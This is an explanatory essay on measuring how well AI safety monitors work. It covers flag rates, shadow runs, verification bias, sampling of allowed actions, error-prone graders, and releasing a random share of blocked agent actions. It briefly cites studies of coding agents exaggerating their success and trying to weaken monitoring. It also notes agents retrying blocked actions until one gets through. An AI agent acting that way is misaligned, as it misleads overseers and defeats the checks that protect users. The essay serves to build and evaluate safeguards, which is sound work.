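The main text attributes the 0.05% to a month of shadow running, but an appendix figure's caption attributes all the production rates to the first week after deployment. The 0.073% is probably the better baseline, because it appears in the same table as the 0.05% and has the same definition. In that table, though, two intermediate designs flagged even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, months before the shadow run, CyberScoop quoted the company saying it had already cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing them. If the starting point was 0.38%, most of the 87% drop came before the new system.

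### Why a flag rate is not an error rate

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries and report no labels separating harmful queries from harmless ones. The table shows what 50 flags in 100,000 queries could mean.

| Harmful among the 50 flagged | Harmful among the 99,950 unflagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
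|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 450 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.049% | 100% |
| 0 | 50 | 0.05% | 0% |

The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If harmful queries are rare, the monitor can't have flagged much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones, so Anthropic's wording fairly describes the worst case. But the flag rate puts no lower limit on recall, which is zero in the last row.

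Developers can also choose the flag rate by moving the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their last-generation system so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their evidence that the new system catches harmful requests comes from testers who spent about 1,736 hours trying to get past it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. On that test, it did better than the two designs with lower flag rates. The result doesn't measure recall on live traffic, because the testers' attempts were not a sample of what harmful users ask.

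Labels would have to come from outside the monitor, because any monitor scored against its own flags has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of zero. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that in practice the deployed classifier's flags define what counts as safe.

### Shadowing behind another monitor

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains to customers that Sonnet 4.5 already had classifiers that blocked requests. The shadow run therefore used traffic that another safeguard was filtering. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the new system also scored queries that the old one blocked. If it didn't, the results cover only the queries that the old system let through.

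Suppose the operator in the running example tries out a new monitor behind the old one. The counts for the new monitor are invented.

| | Harmful, new monitor flags | Harmful, new monitor misses | Harmless, new monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the old monitor (98,000) | 70 | 30 | 430 |
| Blocked by the old monitor (2,000) | 180 | 20 | 820 |
| All actions (100,000) | 250 | 50 | 1,250 |

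The operator can learn only the figures in the top row. In that row, the new monitor flags 500 of 98,000 actions, or 0.5%, but it would flag 1.5% of all traffic. Its recall is 70% in that row and 83% on all traffic. An operator who replaced the old monitor on this evidence would expect the new one to miss 30 harmful actions, but it would miss 50, because it lets through 20 that the old one stopped.

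The top row is the right evidence for deciding whether to add the new monitor while keeping the old one. Adding it would stop 70 more harmful actions and 430 more harmless ones. To decide whether to replace the old monitor, the operator should send each proposed action to both monitors before the old one acts. That gives the correct flag rate, but the outcomes of the 2,000 blocked actions remain unknown. If the old monitor blocks requests before the model answers, the new one also has no answer to score.

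### When the harm is too severe

An operator shouldn't run a safeguard in shadow with nothing else in place if a single missed case could be catastrophic or irreversible. If the harms are deletions that a backup can undo, 200 in a month might be acceptable in exchange for good data, provided the people affected have agreed to the risk, but even one release of instructions for a chemical weapon might be too many. The operator would also be recording warnings and then letting the actions happen, which is hard to defend to the people they hurt. One compromise is to enforce the safeguard on the most dangerous kinds of action and run it in shadow on the rest, but the results then apply only to the less dangerous kinds.

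Another option is to have one monitor enforce and a second only record. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this arrangement for weapons-related requests. Real-time classifiers block, and more powerful ones examine the traffic offline, where they can be slower and use more compute. The offline classifiers can find attacks that got past the real-time ones, but they can't show what a blocked user would have done with an answer. Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from real-time blocking. Logging the classifiers' verdicts on those users' work could show how often the classifiers would interrupt legitimate research, although vetted users are a poor guide to everyone else.

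Delaying an action sometimes reveals its outcome without the damage. Instead of deleting a flagged folder, the system can hide it for 30 days and tell the agent that it was deleted. If someone asks for the files, deleting them would have done harm, and the operator can restore them. This works badly for a folder that people need only once a year. It works even worse for anything that leaves the company, such as an email, because holding it for review also prevents the consequences that the operator needs to observe.

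Testing a safeguard on historical traffic adds no new risk, since any harm that traffic caused has already happened. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 past conversations. A monitor that flags 0.05% of conversations would flag an average of 2.5 in a sample of that size, and about 8% of such samples would contain no flags, so the sample has to be large. Past traffic also comes from older models and has already passed through the safeguards in force at the time, so the operator again sees only what those safeguards let through. Spotify's *Counterfactual Logging* warns of a similar problem in recommendation systems, where logged data become less reliable the more a new system's choices would differ from the old one's. The company uses such logs to screen candidate systems and relies on randomised experiments for claims about cause and effect.

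## Checking the cases the safeguard let pass

To find out how much harm the monitor missed in the running example, reviewers need to check only the 98,000 actions it allowed, though few operators can check them all. Reviewing the 2,000 blocked actions can't reveal any misses, even though the monitor marked those actions as suspicious.

### Verification bias

Suppose reviewers examine only the blocked actions and judge 400 of them harmful. The monitor caught every harmful action they know about, so its recall appears to be 400/400, or 100%.

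Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is above some threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that this leaves little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. Checking only the positives makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high. It also makes the false-positive rate look too high, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, because healthy people who tested negative are missing from the count.

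Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let F mean that the monitor flagged an action, N that it did not, and H that the action is harmful. Recall is Pr(F | H), and Bayes' rule turns it into quantities that are easier to estimate:

recall = Pr(H | F) Pr(F) / [Pr(H | F) Pr(F) + Pr(H | N) Pr(N)]

The log gives Pr(F) and Pr(N) exactly, here 2% and 98%. The other two terms, Pr(H | F) and Pr(H | N), are estimated from the share of harmful cases among those reviewers checked in each group. This assumes that within each group the checked cases are as likely to be harmful as the unchecked ones, so that Pr(H | N, checked) = Pr(H | N), and likewise for F.

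That assumption is safe if only the test result affects who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the estimates within each group also go wrong if doctors refer patients for other reasons too. A random sample of allowed actions meets the condition, but a sample of sessions that users complained about would probably make the monitor look worse than it is.

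### Estimating the misses

In the running example, we have so far assumed about 100 missed harms and 200 harmful actions among those blocked. A real operator has to estimate both numbers. Suppose reviewers draw 10,000 of the 98,000 allowed actions at random, wait 30 days because harm can take that long to appear, and find 5 that did harm. They also read all 2,000 blocked actions and judge 400 harmful from their content.

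| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, all 2,000 checked | 400 | 1,600 |
| Allowed, the 10,000 checked | 5 | 9,995 |
| Allowed, scaled up to 98,000 | 49 | 97,951 |

Each sampled action stands for 9.8 allowed ones, so the five harmful actions in the sample mean the monitor missed about 49. The 95% interval is wide, from about 16 to 114, and includes the 100 assumed earlier. With 49 misses, recall is 400/449, or 89%, and the false-positive rate is 1.6%. The uncertainty about the misses alone means recall could be anywhere from 78% to 96%. Without scaling up the sample, recall would be miscalculated as 400/405, or 99%, and the false-positive rate as 1,600/11,595, or 14%.

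The correction is unreliable with so few misses. In simulations, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that it performs poorly when a study finds few false negatives. The estimate can vary widely by chance. If the true number of misses were 49, about one sample in nine would contain 2 or fewer harmful actions, giving an estimate of at most 20. About one in eight would contain 8 or more, giving an estimate of at least 78.

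The figure of 400 has a different weakness. Those actions never ran, so reviewers could only guess what they would have done, whereas they saw what the 5 missed actions did. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification. In its example, a study of lung scans, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test for a blood clot, and the researchers classified the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later.

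A reviewer who reads a deletion command may not know that the folder had a backup, so reviewers who judge from content are likely to overestimate harm. If only 200 of the 400 actions would have done harm, recall is 200/249, or 80%. Finding out how many would have done harm would mean letting some of them run. A check that avoids this is to have reviewers also judge the 10,000 allowed actions from content, before they see the outcomes. This shows how often their judgments match what the commands did, but only for commands the monitor classified as safe.

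### When reviewers find nothing

If the 10,000 sampled actions had included no harmful ones, the estimate of misses would be zero, even though the safeguard could still have missed some. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/*n* on the share *p* of allowed actions that are harmful. The chance of finding no harmful actions in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

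If reviewers check 10,000 actions and find no misses, the limit is 0.03%, or about 29 misses among the 98,000 allowed actions. If the 400 is right, recall is then at least 93%. To lower the limit to 10 misses, reviewers would have to check about 29,400 actions and find no misses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. In 100,000 sampled conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

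The rule works only if reviewers recognise harm when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a drug trial reports no harm, how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. If the reviewers in the running example notice only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to about 59.

An operator can also apply the rule to one kind of action at a time, as drug-safety specialists do with age groups. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sampled actions were database commands and all were harmless. The limit for database commands is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 20 times the limit for actions overall. It is higher because fewer actions were checked, so it is no sign that database commands are dangerous. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they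 are.

### Spending the review budget

In the simple random sample, 9,995 of the 10,000 reviews found nothing (these counts are invented). The operator can use the monitor's scores to focus on actions where reviewers are more likely to find a problem. In a stratified sample, the operator sorts the allowed actions into bands by score, reviews a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and weights each finding by the number of actions it stands for.

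| Monitor's score | Allowed actions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 1,000 | 13 | 2 | 26 |
| Middling | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 80,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 98,000 | 10,000 | 16 | | 50 |

The reviewers find 16 harmful actions instead of 5 for the same effort. Without the weights, 16 in 10,000 would give an estimate of 157 misses, about three times the true number. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, shows the same effect in real data. Its sample deliberately included extra packages with scripts and rare kinds of flaw. Of the packages sampled, 38.7% were vulnerable, but the weighted estimate was 27.3%.

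Precision improves less than the extra findings suggest. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 21 misses to about 17, and most of the remaining error comes from the single harmful action drawn from the low band. If the reviewers had not happened to draw it, the estimate would have been 34.

Neyman allocation is the textbook way to divide a fixed number of reviews. It gives each band reviews in proportion to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the band's harm rate. When harm is rare, a band with 100 times another's harm rate should have about 10 times the share of its actions reviewed. At the rates in the table, the best split is roughly 1,300, 2,100 and 6,600. So the operator should move reviews towards the low band, even though reviewers will almost never find harm there. The harm rates aren't known in advance, so the operator needs a small pilot or last month's results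 to set the split. An operator who wants to find and fix misses, rather than count them, should instead concentrate on the band just below the threshold.

Reviewing blocked actions draws on the same budget. If reviewers read a random 500 of the 2,000 blocked actions and judged 100 harmful, they would still estimate that 400 of the 2,000 were harmful, with a 95% interval of about 340 to 460. With misses held at 49, recall would vary only between 87% and 90% across that interval, far less than it varies with the uncertainty about the misses. The 1,500 reviews saved would improve the recall estimate more if they were used on allowed actions.

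Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a finer version that the image-sharing site Pinterest runs every day. Instead of sorting content into bands, the system gives each item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

views × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's safety models, and γ controls how strongly it affects selection. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. The estimate divides each finding by that item's chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share of violations found in samples drawn by views alone.

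Relying too heavily on the scores to choose cases makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because the weights became very uneven. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the intervals widened but the estimates stayed centred on the true value. An operator can therefore use even a mediocre monitor to choose which cases to review, provided something else decides whether each case was harmful.

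### Graders that make mistakes

A language model could grade all 98,000 allowed actions, which would eliminate sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a model cost Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review. But a grader that is almost always right can still badly misjudge how common a rare harm is. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful actions and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful.

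| | Actions | Marked harmful by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 49 | 44 |
| Harmless | 97,951 | 98 |
| All | 98,000 | 142 |

The true harm rate is 0.05%, but the grader's estimate is 0.145%, nearly three times as high. More than two-thirds of the actions it flags are harmless. Missed harmful actions have little effect by comparison, because they can lower the count by at most 49, while the grader could wrongly flag any of a much larger number of harmless actions. For this reason, Pinterest tunes its grader to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall acceptable.

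Some published findings about AI systems report rates this low. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot for signs that a user could come away with a distorted view of reality. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about that many even if no conversation had severe potential.

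Rogan and Gladen's correction from 1978 removes the expected false positives. If θ is the true rate, *r* the grader's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the measured rate *m* is made up of correct and incorrect findings:

*m* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) is 0.05%, the true rate. The formula is undefined if *r* equals *f*, since a grader that marks harmful and harmless actions equally often carries no information, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. This is rarely the problem in practice. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say it is more common for the formula to give a negative rate, which happens often, and for it to treat the grader's error rates as known when they are only estimates.

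Both problems are severe when harm is rare. Suppose people test the grader on 10,000 actions they know are harmless, and it wrongly marks 10 of them. The best estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The correction gives about 106 misses at the low end of that interval and a negative number at the high end. After 10,000 human checks, the operator is no better informed than after the plain random sample.

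People's time is better spent checking everything the grader marks. In the example that is only 142 actions, of which they would confirm 44, and *f* then no longer matters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) took a similar approach to 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, but used a language model instead of people for the second pass. That pass kept only 53.9% of the 29,896 problems the first had reported. In some of the mistakes that led the researchers to add it, the grader had flagged behaviour that the developer didn't mind, or had marked the agent's actions as a problem because the log left out files that would have explained them.

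The operator still has to estimate the grader's recall, *r*, to account for harmful actions it overlooked, and that requires harmful examples. The random sample of 10,000 contained five. If the grader recognises four of them, its recall could be anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the 44 confirmed harms could imply between 44 and 155 misses by the monitor. Testing the grader on harmful actions that the monitor blocked would supply more examples, but those may be easier to recognise. A grader built on the same model as the monitor is likely to miss the same harms. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the grader's errors on a random part of the same weighted sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range, which introduces a small bias but reduces the variance, especially when human labels are scarce.

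### Rare misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has used sampling to measure how often its released models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers drew user turns uniformly at random and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the model's replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They measured these rates mainly to test forecasts made before release.

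One of the behaviours was "calculator hacking", in which a model calls its search tool as if it were a calculator. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000 turns. A simple random sample of 10,000 turns would contain three or four cases, so measuring the rate with any precision took samples of this size. The researchers also set in advance a detection threshold of about 0.003% for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had seen before.

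The rates come from graders that Williams and colleagues say may be imperfect, though validated. A false-positive rate of 0.03% would account for 30 of the 35.2 cases. The difference between two releases' rates is more reliable than the rates themselves, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel in a ratio, so it could still distort a claim that misbehaviour doubled.

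The sample also covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, the company's coding agent. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that run commands. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is closer to the running example. It used model graders to check 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts for exaggerated claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in a sample that size could still occur in about one transcript in 2,900.

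## Releasing a random share of blocked cases

Reviewers in the running example read the 2,000 blocked actions and judged 400 of them harmful, but this was a guess because none of the actions ran. The most direct way to check such a guess is for the operator to allow a small random share of the actions that the monitor would block and observe what they do. The operator then counts each released action as representing many others that stayed blocked.

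### Stripe's fraud model

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses. Its fraud system, Radar, gives each payment a risk score and can block it. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why the company lets through some payments that it would otherwise block.

In Manapat's example, a team trains a model on payments from January to September 2013 and tests it on October's. It leaves out the last two months because cardholders take time to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. The model does well, so the team starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later, the team trains a new model the same way on 2014 data, and it does much worse. The 2014 data has no outcomes for payments that the first model blocked, which leaves much less fraud to learn from. A model trained on such data also leans towards the kinds of fraud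 that the old one missed, as Manapat noted in an earlier abstract. Fraudsters change their behaviour too, but Manapat says that this doesn't explain so large a drop in performance.

The simplest remedy is to allow a random 5% of the payments that score above 50. Each allowed payment then represents 20 payments, including itself. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures for a million payments.

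| Score | Payments | Outcome known | Fraud found | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, so its recall is 89%. Real fraud is much rarer than in this example, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*. The team uses the same weights to train the next model, so that the released payments also represent the blocked ones in its training data.

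A flat 5% release rate is wasteful, though. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the team loses money and learns little by releasing it, while a payment that scores 51 could easily be genuine. Stripe therefore lowered the release probability as the score rose. In Manapat's illustration, the probability is 30% at a score of 55 and 20% at 65, and at 100 it might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He suggests thinking of the losses as a budget, as if the risk team had agreed to lose $10,000 a month to fraud. For every payment, the system logs the score, the release probability, the decision the model would have made and the decision that took effect.

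### Inverse-probability weighting

Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. For each action *i* that the monitor would block, let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the action would do harm when allowed and 0 if not. Let πᵢ be its release probability, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the operator releases it and 0 if not. The number of harmful actions among those the monitor would block is *h*, the sum of all the *Y*ᵢ. The estimate of it is

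*ĥ* = Σ *R*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / πᵢ

Only released actions add anything to the sum, so the operator never needs an outcome that nobody saw. A harmful action has a chance πᵢ of adding 1/πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds πᵢ × 1/πᵢ, which is 1. A harmless action always adds 0. The average of the sum is therefore exactly *h*, which makes the sum an unbiased estimate of *h*, although any single estimate can still be far off.

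This argument depends on overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being allowed. If πᵢ is zero for a harmful action, that action never enters the sum, and *ĥ* will be too low on average. The release also has to follow the logged probability. If an engineer cancels the frightening ones among the selected actions, the true release probability of those actions is lower than the logged one, and the estimate again comes out too low.

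Suppose the operator in the running example releases a random 5% of the 2,000 actions, or 100 actions, and 8 of them do harm within 30 days. Each released action has a weight of 20, so the estimate is 160 harmful actions among the 2,000, with a 95% interval of about 82 to 300. Blocking all 2,000 would have prevented about 160 harms, but the monitor prevented about 152 because 8 of the released actions did harm.

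The monitor blocked an estimated 160 harmful actions and, based on the sample of allowed actions, missed about 49. Its recall is therefore 160/209, or 77%, compared with 89% using the reviewers' judgement. Recall would be only 86% even at the top of the interval for the blocked actions, so the reviewers probably overestimated harm. The monitor's precision falls from 20% to 8%, which means that more than nine in ten blocked actions were harmless.

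The calculation treats the 2,000 actions as separate events, but often they are not. Manapat points out that a fraudster whose card is declined will try again, so he recommends releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together. Coding agents also retry blocked actions. If an agent attempts the same deletion ten times and each attempt has a 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The operator should draw the random number once per task and use it for every attempt in that task.

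### Combining release with prediction

The operator now has two estimates of harm among the blocked actions, 400 from reading them all and 160 from releasing a few. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Let *m*ᵢ be the predicted chance that action *i* would do harm. The doubly robust estimate is

*ĥ* = Σ [*m*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / πᵢ]

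The first term adds up the predictions for all 2,000 actions. The second uses the released actions to measure how wrong the predictions were, and corrects the total.

Suppose last month's releases showed that 35% of the actions that reviewers judged harmful did harm, as did 1% of the others. At those rates, the predicted total is 400 × 35% + 1,600 × 1%, or 156 harms. This month's 100 releases include 20 actions that reviewers judged harmful and 80 that they didn't, so the operator expects 7.8 harms among them and sees 8. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by 20 gives a correction of 4, which brings the estimate to 160 again.

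The doubly robust formula helps when the random sample is unrepresentative. If reviewers had judged 26 of the 100 released actions harmful, there might have been 10 harms instead of 8, and weighting alone would have given an estimate of 200. The doubly robust formula corrects for the larger share of actions judged harmful. The operator would have expected 9.84 harms in this sample, so the estimate would be 156 + 20 × (10 − 9.84), or about 159. Compared with weighting alone, the formula lowers the standard error from about 55 to about 46.

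Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the operator assumes that every action reviewers judged harmful would certainly do harm, the formula still gives 160, but the standard error rises to about 73. The estimate stays unbiased because the release probabilities are right. It would also be unbiased if the probabilities were wrong and the predictions right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the logged probabilities are off by 10% and the predictions by 20 percentage points, the estimated harm rate is off by about 2 points.

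Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets in which they knew every outcome for each case. They hid all but one outcome per case, chosen at random, and repeated this 500 times. Estimates from predictions alone were badly biased, while those from weighting alone were not. The doubly robust estimates were unbiased and varied less than the weighting estimates.

If nobody logged the release probabilities, someone has to estimate them afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records of 23 sessions with a health chatbot but had to reconstruct how likely the system had been to choose each tool and reply style. The reconstructed probabilities for tools differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average.

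### A threshold that nobody has used

Evaluators can also use data from a random release to estimate how a different monitor would have performed. Estimating one decision rule's performance from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation. Manapat's smallest example has only four payments with known outcomes.

| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Genuine |
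| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The company blocked payments that scored above 50. To evaluate a threshold of 62, Manapat adds up the weights of the payments that scored above it. They total 5 and are all fraud, so precision is 100%. The weighted total of fraud is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. The threshold of 50 has the same recall, but its precision is 5/9, or 56%. At 40, recall would be 100% and precision 60%. Four payments are too few to draw conclusions about fraud, but the arithmetic is the same for millions. The same records can also be used to test any number of thresholds or new models, whereas an ordinary trial that splits live traffic tests only the versions it runs. An operator who tries hundreds of rules and picks the best should still check it on newly released cases, because some rules will do well by luck.

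Recommendation systems use this method routinely, since a bad recommendation does little damage. Pinterest, for example, chooses ranking settings completely at random for some of its traffic. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers score a candidate rule for choosing settings on the requests where the random choice matched the rule's choice.

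Now suppose the operator in the running example releases actions with a probability that falls as their score rises, as Stripe does. Of the 2,000 actions, 1,500 are borderline and 500 have high scores. The operator releases 6% of the borderline ones and 2% of the high-scoring ones. These are new invented counts.

| | Would be blocked | Released | Harms | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
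| Borderline | 1,500 | 90 | 3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| High-scoring | 500 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 7 | | 250 |

There is one fewer harm than before, but the estimate is 250 instead of 160. The 95% interval is roughly 90 to 410, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the ten high-scoring actions. One more harm among those ten would have raised the estimate to 300, and one fewer would have lowered it to 200.

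Stripe ran into an extreme version of this. When Manapat's team tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures fluctuated because a payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. A single such payment entering or leaving the window was enough to change the results.

The ten high-scoring actions matter much less if the operator is only deciding whether to raise the threshold to allow the 1,500 borderline actions.

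| Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 250 | 1,750 | 12.5% | 84% |
| Higher | 200 | 300 | 40% | 67% |

Raising the threshold would let through about 1,450 more harmless actions and about 50 more harmful ones. The interval for the harmful actions is about 17 to 140, based entirely on the 90 borderline releases. An operator can therefore have decent evidence about where to set the threshold while knowing fairly little about how much harm the monitor prevents in total.

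### What the estimate costs

Every harm counted in these estimates happened to someone. The expected harm from one case is its release probability, times the chance that it does harm if released, times the severity of that harm. An operator can estimate this before releasing anything and should account for it in the design.

The flat 5% release allowed eight harms. A shadow run, with enforcement switched off, would have allowed about 160 on the same actions. Getting a more precise estimate means allowing more harm. To halve the standard error of the estimate of 160, the operator would have to release about 17% of the blocked actions and accept about 28 harms. An operator who could accept only one expected harm a month would release about 12 actions a month and take about eight months to collect 100 releases. In any one month, there is a 37% chance that none of the 12 does harm, which would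 make that month's estimate zero.

The next table compares ways of dividing the releases, assuming that 3.3% of borderline actions and 40% of high-scoring ones are harmful.

| Design | Borderline released | High-scoring released | Expected harms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling probability, as above | 90 | 10 | 7 | 81 |
| Same 5% for all | 75 | 25 | 12.5 | 57 |
| Most precise for 100 releases | 52 | 48 | 21 | 50 |
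| Most precise for 7 expected harms | 51 | 13 | 7 | 77 |

The third design is Neyman allocation, which was harmless when used to choose which allowed actions to review. When used to choose which blocked actions to release, it releases almost a tenth of the most dangerous ones and triples the harm, because the cases whose outcomes are most useful to know are also the least safe to release.

In the last row, the limit is on harm rather than on the number of releases, and the best design releases nearly the same share of both groups, 3.4% and 2.6%. Making the release probability fall steeply as the score rises therefore needs a further reason. One reason could be that high-scoring actions do worse damage when they do harm. Another could be that the operator mainly wants to know where to put the threshold.

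*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives a similar square-root rule for choosing what a recommendation system shows users while collecting data. The outcome is whether someone plays the recommended item, so the most informative data come from items people are likely to enjoy, which also means better recommendations for users. In one simulation, 1,000 observations collected this way gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 collected by choosing items uniformly at random. When the outcome is harm, the same rule would release more of the cases likely to cause it.

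Some researchers therefore include a limit on harm when they define the problem. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that data-collection rules designed only for precision can cause severe damage, and they look for the rule that gives the most precise estimates while satisfying a safety constraint. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) does this for single decisions. Neither approach determines how much harm an operator should accept.

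An operator who refuses to release certain actions, often rightly, should report the estimate as covering only the rest. Setting the release probability of the worst cases to zero and keeping the formula biases the estimate. Douglas and colleagues show that this can still reduce the average squared error, because the bias is bounded, while very small probabilities inflate the variance without limit. As an absurd extreme, they describe a design that collects nothing relevant and always estimates zero, so it has no variance.

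### Apple tasting

A monitor that keeps learning faces a related problem, which computer scientists call apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner that accepts or rejects cases one at a time and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that the name comes from a packing plant, where a learner looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it, and only tasting reveals whether it was rotten. For a monitor, allowing an action is equivalent to tasting an apple.

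A learner that wrongly rejects one kind of apple will never taste that kind again, so it can't discover its mistake. According to *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), one of the algorithms by Helmbold and colleagues addresses this by tasting a random selection of the apples it had decided not to taste. Stripe's release works in much the same way, but its purpose is to estimate how well a model performs, whereas an apple-tasting algorithm is meant to minimize its total mistakes, including those it makes in order to learn.

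Learning from selective labels does not always require random decisions, although *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a paper on fair decision-making, cites earlier work for the claim that it does. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) prove that a learner can do without randomness whenever the problem is learnable at all and some available rule is always right. It still has to accept cases that it expects to be bad, and it makes more mistakes than a learner that uses randomness. For the harder learnable problems, a learner makes roughly *k* + √*T* mistakes over *T* cases with randomness and roughly √(*kT*) without it, where *k* is the number that the best available rule would make. With 100,000 cases and *k* = 100, that is about 400 mistakes with randomness and 3,200 without, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without randomness also leaves no release probabilities,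 so nobody can weight its data afterwards.

The √*T* scaling is encouraging for large operators, because four times the traffic requires only about twice as many extra mistakes. But I would not rely on it for AI safeguards.

In the theory, all mistakes count equally, so blocking a harmless command is as bad as allowing one that leaks a company's source code. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describes a version in which the learner picks which case to judge next. That version would suit an operator with a queue of held actions better than one whose agent is waiting for an answer.

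### Holdouts and their critics

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, similarly exempts a small share of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement so that it can compare them with posts it acted on, according to its statement *Integrity holdouts*. The version dated March 2026 sets a 28-day limit on the delay, while an undated copy sets a 7-day limit. Meta never delays enforcement for severe violations such as child exploitative imagery, so its holdouts can't be used to measure how much harm that enforcement prevents.

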